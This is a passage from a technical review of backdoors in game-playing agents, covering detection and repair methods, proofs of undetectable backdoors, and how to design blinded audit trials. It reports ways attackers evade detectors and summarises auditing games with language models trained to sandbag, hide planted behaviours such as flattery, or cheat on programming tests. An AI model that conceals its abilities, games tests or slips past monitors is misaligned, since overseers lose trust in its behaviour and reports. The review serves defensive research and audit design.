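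Single searches failed often. The lowest success rates were 11.6% for four-legged agents and 36.6% for humanoids. If searches succeed independently with probability 0.116, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is

1 − 0.884ⁿ

which is 31% for three searches and 99% for 40. A run of 2,500 training rounds took about six hours on one graphics card.

One of the four games, the wrestling game Sumo, was an easy test because the backdoored agents were so sensitive to unfamiliar moves that even an untrained opponent could trigger them.

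An attacker who knows about PolicyCleanse can evade it by making the agent fail more slowly. Guo and colleagues tried this with one agent per game, and all four agents escaped detection. But the attack also became at least 19.6% less effective, and in three games the triggered agent did almost as well as one that had not seen the trigger. PolicyCleanse therefore limited the damage from the one evasion they tried, even though it missed the backdoors. Guo and Huang (2026) report in *PolicyGuard* that PolicyCleanse did no better than chance against the hard-coded backdoors in their tests, so its perfect score applies to one family of attacks.

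### Watching the agent while it runs

An owner who can't find the trigger in advance can try to stop the agent from acting on it when it appears. In 2022, Bharti and colleagues proposed a method that cleans each observation before the agent receives it, removing anything that doesn't fit the patterns of clean play. When Vyas and colleagues tested the method in the Atari game Breakout, it removed a white square in the corner but not a trigger that looked like a missing brick, because missing bricks are normal in the game.

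They then looked at the network's activations, the numbers its neurons output as it processes an observation. This experiment used the lava grid rather than Breakout. The trigger, a particular arrangement of ordinary lava squares, made the agent walk into the lava. Many of the 256 neurons they examined responded differently to the trigger than to the goal.

The detector uses a normal range for each neuron, based on activations recorded in 10,000 episodes without the trigger. The best version used the range from the 2nd to the 98th percentile. This range excludes 4% of each neuron's activations in clean play, so about 10 of the 256 neurons will be outside it at a typical moment. If many more are outside, the detector reports a trigger. It caught 92% of the episodes with the trigger and raised a false alarm in 3% of those without.

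The detector is less useful when attacks are rare. Suppose an agent runs 1,000 episodes a day and one of them contains the trigger. The detector will probably catch that one, but it will also raise about 30 false alarms, and someone has to respond to each. The detector also classifies whole episodes, so the reported rates do not show how often the warning comes before the agent reaches the lava.

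The figures are probably somewhat optimistic because Vyas and colleagues compared nine ranges, each with 80 thresholds, and reported the best result. An owner can measure false alarms on clean episodes but needs examples of the trigger to find out which setting detects it best. The paper also does not report how a clean agent's neurons respond to the same lava pattern. If they respond as strongly, the detector may be detecting an unusual scene rather than a backdoor. That would still be a useful warning, but it would not prove that anyone had tampered with the policy.

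PolicyGuard monitors an agent for backdoors without access to its network. Guo and Huang record the agent's observations and actions in a clean environment and fit a Gaussian process to them, much as EDGE does to rank the steps of an episode. The variance of the model's predictions is low for situations similar to the recorded ones and high for unfamiliar ones, and PolicyGuard treats high variance as a sign of a backdoor. Because the model needs complete episodes as input, PolicyGuard inserts the latest steps into recorded episodes so that it can check each step before the game ends.

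The average AUROC across seven games was about 0.86. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen step with an active backdoor gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen normal step, and guessing would give 0.5. The detection rate and the number of false alarms depend on the threshold the owner chooses. Guo and Huang prove that the variance for normal steps shrinks to zero as the number of recorded episodes approaches infinity. With a finite number, a rare but harmless situation can look as suspicious as a trigger.

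### A backdoor that is not active

Ma and colleagues also compared activations, and their result seems to contradict the one from the lava grid. They plotted the activations of clean and backdoored policies using t-SNE, which represents long lists of numbers as points on a plane and places similar lists close together. The points for the two kinds of policy were indistinguishable. The policies also reached nearly identical situations over 10,000 steps.

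The two results can both be correct because the experiments compared different things. Vyas and colleagues compared a network's activations when the trigger was visible with its activations when it was not. Ma and colleagues compared a clean network with a backdoored one, with no trigger present in either case. A planted behaviour can strongly affect the neurons when it is active and barely affect them the rest of the time.

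An owner who audits a policy before using it is in the second situation. He can record as many activations as he likes, but without the trigger they may look like a clean network's. The recordings therefore cannot show that the policy has no backdoor, though they are useful later as a baseline for monitoring. He could learn more by having a trained opponent search for triggers and checking the activations during each attempt.

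An inactive backdoor could still leave a trace that does not appear in the t-SNE plots. Reducing hundreds of activations to two dimensions loses most of the detail, so a difference confined to a few neurons might not show. A statistical test on each neuron, or a direct examination of the weights, could be more sensitive.

### Recovering the trigger after an attack

*SHINE* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses explanations to remove a backdoor, but only after the trigger has appeared in play. It first finds the steps that mattered most in games the agent lost, using a version of EDGE that calculates separate step weights for each game because a trigger can appear at any time.

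At the critical steps, the program hides as many features of the observation as it can without changing the agent's action. The features it cannot hide are the suspected trigger. In Pong, this leaves a small patch of pixels in the top left corner. Finally, the program retrains the agent to score better when the trigger is present, while limiting how much its action probabilities change in other situations.

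The recovered triggers matched the real ones closely, with F1 scores between 0.93 and 0.998 in seven environments. An F1 score of 1 means the program found the whole trigger and nothing else. The table shows the percentage of games that backdoored robots won before and after retraining.

| Game | Trigger present: before | Trigger present: ordinary retraining | Trigger present: SHINE | No trigger: before | No trigger: SHINE |
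|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 17.9 | 27.8 | 48.2 | 49.8 | 49.5 |
| Sumo (humanoids) | 10.4 | 23.6 | 32.4 | 29.3 | 33.5 |
| Run to Goal (four-legged) | 16.2 | 37.6 | 52.4 | 52.0 | 52.9 |

SHINE restored roughly normal performance in all three games, and ordinary retraining did not. The explanation clearly helped here, much more than explanations did in the EDGE-based repairs of ordinary mistakes. A planted fault may be easier to repair once it has appeared because it has the same single cause every time, whereas an agent that loses at Pong may have made a different mistake in each game.

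Yuan and colleagues do not report a detection or false-alarm rate. They recommend applying SHINE to every agent without first deciding which ones have backdoors. In the same three games, applying it to clean agents changed their win rates by less than one percentage point when no trigger was present.

SHINE can work with only 20 lost games, but by then the attacker has already succeeded several times. That may be acceptable in a video game but not in a car. For pixel triggers, SHINE also assumes that the trigger is small and stays in one place. The experiments do not show what a person could learn from a recovered trigger, because the whole process is automated. A person who sees a pixel trigger could at least check whether it belongs in the game.

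### Backdoors inserted after training

An attacker can also edit a finished network, as Vyas and colleagues did in their 2025 experiments on six Atari games. The edited networks took the planted action at least 99% of the time when the trigger was present, and kept 85% to 100% of their normal score when it was absent. Scores dropped most in Qbert and Seaquest, by 15% and 13%, which an owner who knows the original network's scores might notice.

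Vyas and colleagues tested two defences, SHINE and *BIRD*, on these networks. In *BIRD*, Chen, Guo and colleagues try to reconstruct the trigger in a clean environment and then remove the backdoor. For comparison, Vyas and colleagues also tested both defences against TrojDRL, an older attack that plants its backdoor during training. The table shows average scores after each defence.

| Game | SHINE, backdoor from training | SHINE, backdoor inserted later | BIRD, backdoor from training | BIRD, backdoor inserted later |
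|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.9 | −20.4 | 20.0 | −19.9 |
| Breakout | 330 | 5 | 275 | 17 |
| Space Invaders | 545 | 190 | 548 | 264 |

Both defences worked well against the older attack but failed against the new one. In Pong, the agent scored −20.4, losing almost every point. SHINE's mathematical guarantee is only that retraining will not make the agent worse when the trigger is present. This score is consistent with that guarantee if the agent was losing just as badly before retraining.

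Vyas and colleagues attribute the failures to the defences' focus on observations and consider neuron activations more promising. But they did not test an activation detector against this attack, so the results from the lava grid may not carry over.

An owner with a trustworthy copy of the original network can detect this kind of tampering without these methods by comparing the two files, usually by computing a short checksum of each. Any edit to the weights will show up. The check takes seconds and works equally well for a decision tree. It does not help if the backdoor was already in the original, or if a corrupted training component inserts it each time the owner retrains.

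### What theory says about detection

PolicyCleanse and SHINE work against particular attacks, but no method can detect every possible backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved two results about this for classifiers in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). Both results rely on cryptographic assumptions that most experts believe but nobody has proved.

The first result is that, if secure digital signatures exist, an attacker can backdoor any classifier in a way that an auditor cannot detect by querying it. Even an auditor who can query both the original and the backdoored version has practically no chance of finding an input on which they differ, unless he has an unrealistic amount of computing power. The argument should also apply to testing an agent by its behaviour, because a policy that picks one of several actions is a kind of classifier, and playing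 games is one way of choosing its inputs. The result does not cover an auditor who can examine the backdoored version's code, since he could find the extra machinery it contains.

The second result covers an auditor with full access, including the weights and the training data, but only for certain simple networks. These networks have one hidden layer with random weights, and training adjusts only the output layer. The attacker follows the normal training procedure but secretly controls the random choices. For one type of network, the proof assumes that the continuous learning with errors problem is hard to solve, and for another it assumes the same of sparse principal component analysis. Under these assumptions, no efficient test for the backdoor can do noticeably better than guessing.

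These two results mean that behavioural testing can never rule out a backdoor planted by a sufficiently skilled attacker. They do not show that the backdoors in existing attacks are undetectable, since those attacks do not use these constructions, or that every large network can hide a backdoor from an auditor who has its weights. The second result is hard to apply to a small decision tree, which has no large set of random weights in which to hide a backdoor.

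### Looking for a planted branch

A reader has a good chance of seeing a backdoor in a small tree. Suppose a Pong tree with ten leaves contains a branch that moves the paddle away from the ball whenever the enemy is at the very top of the screen and the ball is moving slowly. No sensible strategy needs this rule, and the reader can find it without making the situation occur in a game. This is the main advantage of reading the tree over behavioural tests and monitoring, which both depend on the trigger appearing.

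The advantage shrinks as the tree grows. In a tree as large as VIPER's for Pong, many tests exist only because they slightly improved the fit to the training data, and a planted test would look much like them. It would be even harder to spot in a tree with unnamed features, like Qian and Zhao's trees for MsPacman. A careful attacker could also choose a rule that looks like an honest mistake. A reader of the Pong tree could not have known that the agent's reliance on the enemy's paddle was accidental.

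For a large tree, a program can count how often ordinary games reach each leaf. A backdoor should be in one of the leaves they never reach. Clean trees have such leaves too, because VIPER also trains on states that only its earlier, worse trees reached, so the auditor still has to read the unreached leaves. The owner could also prune the unused branches, or distil the policy again in games without the trigger. Either step would probably remove a backdoor, but it may also remove good responses to rare emergencies.

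Verification is more reliable if the owner can state what the agent must never do. On the lava grid, the rule might be that the agent never steps forward when lava is directly ahead. For each leaf that moves the agent forward, a program checks whether any observation with lava ahead could reach it. This takes one pass through the leaves and covers every trigger the features can express, even when the tree is too large to read. In Pong, no single move is always wrong, so the owner would need a proof about the whole game.

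The choice of features also limits what can serve as a trigger. A tree that receives only the current and previous positions can't recognise a sequence of 25 moves unless the sequence leaves some mark on the current state. The backdoored agents in the *PolicyCleanse* experiments were networks with a memory, which let them recognise such sequences. An owner can impose the same limits on an opaque network.

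The detection rates from PolicyCleanse, SHINE and the lava grid all come from tests on neural networks. They do not measure how many planted branches a person would find in a decision tree, or how many harmless branches a person would wrongly suspect.

An attacker who expects someone to read the tree can train the backdoor into the object extractor instead, much as Baniecki and Biecek did with medical image networks. The extractor then outputs the wrong position for the ball whenever the trigger appears. Reading the tree, verifying it, or counting visits to its leaves would not reveal this.

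An extractor is still easier to check than a whole policy in one respect. As Vyas and colleagues point out, there is often no single correct action for an agent to take, whereas the ball in a picture has a definite position. An owner can run a second extractor from a different source and stop the agent whenever the two disagree about the ball's position. The check fails if both extractors contain the same backdoor, which can happen if both started from the same downloaded network.

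## What evidence would show a security gain

The experiments with SCoBots, VIPER and backdoor detectors do not show whether people find more faults in readable policies than in opaque ones that perform equally well. Testing this requires pairs of policies that differ only in readability, faults that the auditors do not know about, and enough pairs and faults to distinguish a real difference from chance. The claims about attacks, repair and robustness need separate tests.

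### A measure for each claim

| Claim | What to measure | What would support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | Faults found per hour of work, and false alarms on clean policies | Auditors find more faults in readable policies and raise no more false alarms |
| Attack | The size of change, number of queries and computing time that a successful attack needs | Attacks on the readable policy cost more, even when the attacker has a copy |
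| Repair | Faults removed, and new faults introduced | People remove more faults from readable policies and introduce no more new ones |
| Robustness | The lowest return an attacker can force within a fixed budget | The readable policy's lowest return is higher |

An auditor can catch every faulty policy by flagging all policies, so the number caught means little without the number of false alarms. Suppose auditors examine 20 faulty and 20 clean policies of each kind. Among the readable policies, they flag 16 faulty ones and 10 clean ones. Among the opaque policies, they flag 11 faulty ones and 1 clean one. The auditors catch more faulty policies when they can read them, but only 16 of the 26 readable policies they flag are faulty (62%), compared with 11 of the 12 opaque ones (92%).

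Readability can help attackers as well as defenders, so a test of the attack claim has to let both sides study the policies. The test could start with a readable and an opaque policy that behave identically. Defenders would get ten hours to examine and improve each one, and attackers would then receive a copy of the result. If the readable policy takes more effort to defeat than the opaque one, the defenders gained more from reading it than the attackers did.

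The lowest return an attacker can force is hard to measure directly, but it lies between the level L that a proof guarantees and the level U that the best attack so far has reached:

L ≤ lowest return ≤ U

If attacks lower a tree's return to 350 and a network's to 200, the tree may still be the weaker policy, because a better attack might lower its return to 100. A proof that the tree's return never falls below 250 would show that the tree is more secure, since an attack has already lowered the network's return to 200.

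### Policies that differ only in readability

Most comparisons are between a decision tree that receives object positions and a neural network that receives pixels. If the tree resists an attack better, the reason may be its inputs rather than the tree itself. Adding a neural network that receives the same object positions separates these two effects. The gap between the pixel network and the object network measures the effect of the features, and the gap between the object network and the tree measures the effect of the tree. Training SCoBots already produces an object network, because their action selector is a small neural network until the researchers distil it.

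When comparing audits, researchers can even hold the agents' behaviour constant, because a neural network built from step functions can reproduce any decision tree exactly. One layer performs the tests, another identifies the leaf, and a last one outputs that leaf's action. The tree and the network take the same action in every situation, so they have the same score, the same faults and the same ε at every state. If auditors with equal access to each find more faults in the tree, it is because they can read it.

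Readability alone cannot make a policy robust, because rewriting the tree as a list of weights makes the rule hard to read without changing any of the policy's actions. A readable policy can be more robust than an opaque one only if someone reads it and improves it, or if requiring readability causes training to produce a different policy.

When comparing separately trained policies, researchers should also match them for skill, because a weak policy has less return to lose. If an attack lowers one agent's return from 100 to 60 and another's from 50 to 40, the second agent loses a smaller share but still does worse under attack. Researchers can train many policies of each kind and compare those with similar returns when there is no attack. They should report the return under attack as well as the percentage lost.

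Both agents must also be tested under the same threat model. Wu and colleagues list five targets of attacks on these systems: the environment, observations, rewards, actions and policies. An attack on a network's observations is not comparable to an attack on a tree's actions, and attacks are also not comparable if the attackers have different knowledge. Zheng and colleagues point out that the earlier attack on robots' observations used the victim's training rewards, whereas their own attacker knows only whether the victim completed its task.

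Even with the same target, the budgets may not match. A limit of one pixel on the ball's reported position can't be compared with a limit of 1/255 on each pixel's brightness. The attacker should therefore change an input that both systems receive, such as the screen image. The object extractor processes the altered image, the tree acts on the result, and the experiment measures the return of the whole system. An experiment that directly alters the tree's features leaves out the object extractor, which might be the easiest part of the system to deceive.

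Several training runs are necessary because two policies trained in the same way can have different weaknesses. Playing 1,000 games with one policy gives a precise estimate for that policy but doesn't show how the next one will perform. Kohler and colleagues repeated their distillation 50 times on classic control tasks, but only ten times on simulated robots and five on Atari games. Attacks also need several runs, and a policy's security should be judged by the most successful one.

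Finally, a fair trial includes a group of auditors who only test the agent's behaviour, for the same number of hours that the other auditors spend reading its decision tree. An auditor who spends four hours reading a tree could have spent them altering the game and watching the agent.

### Why weak attacks give false assurance

An attack fails either because the policy is robust or because the attack is poor. Gradient masking makes these two cases hard to tell apart. It occurs when a gradient attack is used on a decision tree, and a defence can also cause it in a network.

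Suppose a network receives the ball's height above the paddle, h, and moves the paddle up if h − 3 is positive. To protect the network, its owner first rounds h to the nearest multiple of 4. At h = 5, the rounded height is 4 and the paddle moves up. A gradient attack calculates how a tiny change in h affects the result. Here a tiny change leaves the rounded height at 4, so the gradient is zero. The attack then leaves h unchanged, however large a change is allowed, and the protection would look perfect in a table of results.

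The rounding has only moved the boundary between "up" and "stay" from three pixels to two. The attacker now has to lower the height by just over three pixels instead of two at h = 5, but raise it by only two instead of three at h = 0. An attacker who knows about the rounding can use an adaptive attack, ignoring the rounding when he calculates which way to push and applying it when he checks whether the action has changed. He then finds the weakness immediately.

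Three signs suggest that a defence has masked its gradients:

- The attack's success does not rise with its budget. An attacker with no limit could replace the observation with any other, so an attack that still fails must be faulty, unless the policy always takes the same action.
- A simple search that tries changes without using gradients does more damage than the gradient attack.
- Changes calculated on a different network work better than changes calculated on the target itself.

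Even without masking, a test can overestimate robustness if an attacker trained by reinforcement learning fails because it never tried the right behaviour. In one example from Zheng and colleagues, an earlier attack could not make a robustly trained walking robot fall or even slow down, but their own attack made it fall. They also found that a defence that withstood one of the four versions of their attack could fail against another.

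For each policy, researchers should report the lowest return under any attack. If three attacks reduce an agent's return to 3,500, 3,400 and 1,600, the relevant figure is 1,600. The average, about 2,830, depends on how many weak attacks the researchers included.

Exact search works well on a tree but takes too long on a large network, so a fair comparison gives attackers equal time and lets them choose the best method for each policy. Attacks may miss the network's weakest point, so researchers can also run a network verifier. If the smallest change that defeats the tree (its exact ε) is larger than a change already known to defeat the network, a better attack on the network cannot reverse the result for that state.

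### What auditing games have found

An auditing game is an experiment in which one team hides a behaviour in a model and another tries to find it. The games of 2025 and 2026 mostly used language models, which differ from control policies in many ways. These games are still the best source of designs for an audit trial, and they give some idea of how much an auditor gains from seeing a model's internals.

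Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, studied models that conceal what they can do. One team trained two models to perform badly on tests unless the prompt contained a secret trigger, and prepared three harmless models. The team gave some of the harmless models odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, to provoke false alarms. The auditors, who did not know which models were which, had to estimate the probability that each model was concealing its abilities and support every accusation with evidence that a referee could follow.

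After 160 person-hours, the auditors had identified one of the two concealing models but had also accused all three harmless ones. The only model they recommended for use was the other concealing one. They then had 80 more hours, in which they could train the models on a few correct answers. This exposed the concealing model they had missed and cleared one of the harmless ones, but they also became less suspicious of the concealing model they had caught before. Their final verdicts were correct for two of the five models. Taylor and colleagues say they cannot estimate a detection rate from a single team and so few models.

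The auditors had white-box access to the models throughout, including their weights, but no readable account of what the models were doing. They also had programs that looked for signs of deception in the models' activations. Relying on these programs would have led to somewhat better verdicts, but the programs also gave false alarms, and the auditors found their output too hard to interpret to rely on it.

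In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the auditor so that such a game could be repeated many times. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery and a preference for Russia's interests, in 56 models and trained the models not to disclose them. The auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses, and one correct guess counted as a success.

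With ordinary conversation alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools used a second language model to write many varied prompts, and raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0% without looking inside the model. Tools that read or changed the model's activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on some models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions. They lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 points on models that had received the most effective training against confession. All the models had a planted behaviour and the auditor had ten guesses, so these percentages do not account for false alarms.

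One of the tools listed features of the model's activations with plain-language labels. For one model, which cheated on programming tests, the labels mentioned competitive programming problems. This was a good clue, but the auditor still asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. For another model, which opposed regulation of AI, the auditor succeeded in eight of 16 runs with the labels, up from one without them. With two of the tools that used only prompts, it succeeded in 15.

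*Pando* separates the effect of access from the effect of a readable explanation. All 720 of its language models learned to follow a hidden decision tree. Some also learned to explain their decisions truthfully, some learned to give a false explanation that named irrelevant fields, and the rest learned no explanation. An auditor saw a model's answers to ten questions and had to predict its other answers. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

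| What the auditor received besides the ten answers | Models with no trained explanation | Models with true explanations | Models with false explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients for each field | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| A refined gradient method | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| A trace of the network's computation | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

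A true explanation added 8.8 points, more than any tool for inspecting the network's internals. The auditor did slightly worse with a false explanation, though the difference was within the margin of error. Gradients helped in every case because they show which fields affect the answer. Tracing the computation helped little or not at all. The benefit of internal access also depended on how many questions the auditor could ask. With three answers instead of ten, the refined gradient method added about ten points when there was no true explanation.

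The models with true explanations are the closest match to a readable policy. But the auditors in *Pando* predicted answers and did not look for faults, and someone can predict what a policy will do without noticing that it is wrong.

### Audits of smaller models

Language models can also audit prediction models and small policies. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, had GPT-6 Astra audit 32 models that predict how stroke patients will fare. They had planted a flaw in 24 of them, such as underestimating the risk for a group of patients or treating a known risk factor as protective. GPT-6 Astra could only send invented patient data to each model and see its predictions.

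The language model found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. A conventional program that the researchers wrote for these kinds of flaw found all 24, so behavioural testing can be a strong alternative to reading when testers know what to look for. The language model also reported problems in 21 of 24 runs on clean models. Of its reports that a program could check, 60% failed the test that Liu and Yang had set in advance. Most of the failed reports described real irregularities that were too small to pass, but 15% of the checkable reports matched nothing in the model.

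Access to the weights hardly helped the auditor. For two clean neural networks, its description matched the model's predictions with an R² of 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 without them, where 1 is a perfect match. *Computation, not weight access* (2026), an earlier study by the same researchers, found that auditors who could run calculations on the weights did no better or worse than auditors who could run them only on the model's predictions.

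Crayton (2026), in *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space*, tested actual policies, which were small networks that play repeated games. Each network has 1,218 weights, which few people could follow, but a midsize language model recovered the complete rule from the weights in 62 of 66 replies. Since a machine may be able to read a policy that is opaque to a person, a trial has to state who or what the reader is.

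The language model could read the rule but usually could not repair it. Crayton altered some networks in one place and asked the model to repair them. It repaired four of 18, and its typical patch covered only one of the two entries that needed changing. A trial that measured only reading would have missed this weakness.

### A blinded trial with planted faults

These studies suggest a design for a trial with control policies:

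1. Train decision trees for several tasks, with several runs each, and translate every tree into an equivalent network.
2. Plant one fault in some of the trees before translating them, so that the readable and the opaque version contain exactly the same fault. Leave others clean, and give some of the clean ones a strange but harmless habit.
3. Give every policy a random name, and lock the list of faults away before the audits begin.
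4. Assign auditors at random to read the tree, to examine the network's weights, or to test the agent's behaviour only. Everyone may run the agent, everyone has four hours per policy, and nobody sees two versions of the same policy.
5. Have each auditor name a situation and the wrong action the agent takes in it. A program then puts the agent in that situation and checks.

The planted faults should vary in kind and size, since the only flaw that GPT-6 Astra missed in the stroke models was the smallest of the reversed effects. The faults should also differ from what an informed person would guess. An auditor who has read about a Pong agent that relies on the enemy's paddle could guess that fault without help from the tree. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) reports that Claude, another language model, could tell which inputs a policy depends on but relied on prior expectations when asked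 what data a network had learned from.

How researchers plant a fault also affects the result. In *AuditBench*, the average success rate was 51.3% for the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2% for the hardest. A branch added to a tree by hand may be easier to spot than a fault the tree learned, so some of the faults should come from training, as with a corrupted reward or a backdoor. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which reviews how researchers measure the benefit of such tools, warns that gains on planted behaviours may not carry over to natural ones. Pong agents that naturally learned to follow the wrong paddle would be a useful addition.

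Blinding can fail in unexpected ways. While preparing their experiment, Liu and Yang noticed that error messages revealed the software layer that added the planted flaw. They fixed this before the first run and later read the auditor's tool calls to check that it had not looked inside the tool. But they told the auditor which three kinds of problem to look for. Real auditors rarely get such a list, so auditors in a trial of readability should not get one.

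Audits with a time limit also need a rule for verdicts given only because time ran out. *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026) limited each audit to 45 minutes and reported such verdicts separately. Otherwise, last-minute guesses would count the same as confirmed faults.

After the audit, the same people can try to repair the policies. *Weight Space Programming for Vision Language Model Repair* (2026) plants faults in a model's weights so that each repaired weight can be compared with its original value. For policies, comparing actions is better, because different weights can produce the same behaviour. The researchers have the clean tree, so a program can count how often the fault remains and how often the repair changed a correct action. The researchers can then run a new attack on the repaired policy to check whether the repair created another weakness.

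### How many faults are enough

Suppose auditors find 16 of 20 faults in readable policies and 11 of 20 in opaque ones. The detection rates are 80% and 55%, a gain of 25 percentage points. To see how much of that could be chance, one calculates the standard error of the difference:

√(0.80 × 0.20/20 + 0.55 × 0.45/20) ≈ 0.143

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 28 points, to either side, so the true gain could be anywhere from roughly −3 to +53 points. A trial of this size cannot rule out that readability makes no difference, even though 16 against 11 looks convincing.

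With 80 faults in each group and the same detection rates, the standard error falls to about 0.071 and the interval runs from roughly +11 to +39 points. Quadrupling the number of faults halves the interval's width. If the true rates are 80% and 55%, a trial needs about 51 faults per group to have an 80% chance of producing an interval that excludes zero.

This calculation assumes that every audit is independent. If four auditors examine each of 20 faults, the trial has 80 audits but only 20 faults, and some faults will be easy for everyone. Liu and Yang correct for this with the effective sample size:

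n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of audits, m is the number of audits per model and ρ measures how strongly audits of the same model agree. In their experiment, the three runs on each model always agreed, so ρ was 1 and the 72 runs counted as only 24. In the invented trial, a ρ of 0.5 would reduce the 80 audits to an effective 32, and the interval would run from about +3 to +47 points. If all four auditors always agreed, the interval would be as wide as with 20 audits.

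If both versions of a policy contain the same faults, the results can be compared fault by fault. Suppose auditors find ten of the 20 faults in both versions, six only in the tree, one only in the network and three in neither. The totals are again 16 and 11, but only seven faults distinguish the two versions. If readability made no difference, a split at least as uneven as six to one, in either direction, would occur 12.5% of the time. Pairing removes the effect of differences between faults, but it doesn't make up for having so few faults.

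### Grading the existing studies

The table covers the main experiments on policies and, in the last three rows, the audits of other models. For each, it lists the controls the researchers met and the largest gap.

| Study | Compares readable and opaque policies? | Controls met, and the largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Delfosse and colleagues (SCoBots) | Yes | Similar scores in Pong and three seeds, but different inputs |
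| Bastani and colleagues (VIPER) | Yes | Same inputs and exact search on the tree, but no ε reported for the network |
| Cyranka and colleagues | Yes | Same inputs and similar pendulum scores, but no altered observations |
| Kohler and colleagues | Yes | Same inputs and repeated training, but no attacker |
| Rajabpour and colleagues | Yes | Matched inputs in the grid tasks and many seeds, but no attacker |
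| Blüml and colleagues | Yes | Same altered games and three seeds, but different inputs |
| *EDGE* | No | Repeated attacks and repairs, but no retrained opponent |
| Zheng and colleagues | No | Several strong attacks on robust agents, but only neural networks |
| *PolicyCleanse* | No | Many clean agents and one adaptive attack, but only neural networks |
| Taylor and colleagues | No | Blinding and harmless decoys, but only five models in the main game |
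| Sheshadri and colleagues | No | Same auditor with and without each tool, but no measure of false alarms |
| Liu and Yang | No | Blinding, clean models and a behavioural rival, but almost no access to internals |

Six of the studies compare readable policies with opaque ones, and four of those give both kinds the same inputs. None of the six directly tests the robustness claim, because none reports how far an attacker who alters observations can lower the return of readable and opaque policies of equal skill. Cyranka and colleagues come closest, but they changed the simulator rather than the observations, and their pendulum results go against the claim.

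The audit claim has better support, though only from individual cases. Delfosse and colleagues found real faults in a Pong agent by reading its tree, and Marton and colleagues did the same for an agent on the lava grid. Neither team compared auditors who could read the policy with auditors who could only test it.

The best example of repair is still the node that Bastani and colleagues added to their toy Pong tree, but that is one repair by experts. A trial would have to show that other people can make such repairs, and that they succeed more often or more quickly than people who retrain a network.

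### When a proof is enough

An engineer whose controller reads four sensors could reply that he needs none of this evidence, because his policy is small, he knows the equations of motion, and a program can prove that the controller stays within its limits. The proof covers every starting state in its range, whereas a trial only estimates how often the controller stays within those limits. The controller also has no object extractor, so it lacks that weakness.

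He is right about his controller. If the proof covers the property he cares about and the attacker he expects, a trial with human auditors would add little. But he still has to choose the right property. For example, a lander proven never to fire its engine towards the ground could still tip over. Kohler and colleagues say that designing questions to cover every risk is an open problem, and they used 500 randomly generated questions for each task in their experiment.

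The proof also doesn't show that readability made the controller safe. Verification tools also work on neural networks, and *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) points out that the verdict depends on the function a network computes, however its weights are written. The tree and its translation into a network would satisfy the same property, even though only the tree is readable.

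Small demonstrations can support a narrower claim, that trees are easier to verify than networks. VESPA's proofs for MountainCar are fairly good evidence for it. A fair comparison would still require the same inputs, property and time limit for trees and networks, the best verifier for each, and a count of how many equally effective policies of each kind pass.

Results from small tasks may not carry over to larger ones. When Kohler and colleagues used seven characteristics of a task to predict how long its best simple policies take to make a decision, the number of state features accounted for 81% of the predictive importance. Their simple policies could handle the 20 features of Pong but not the 180 of Seaquest. VESPA could not finish a 200-step proof even for CartPole, which has only four features.
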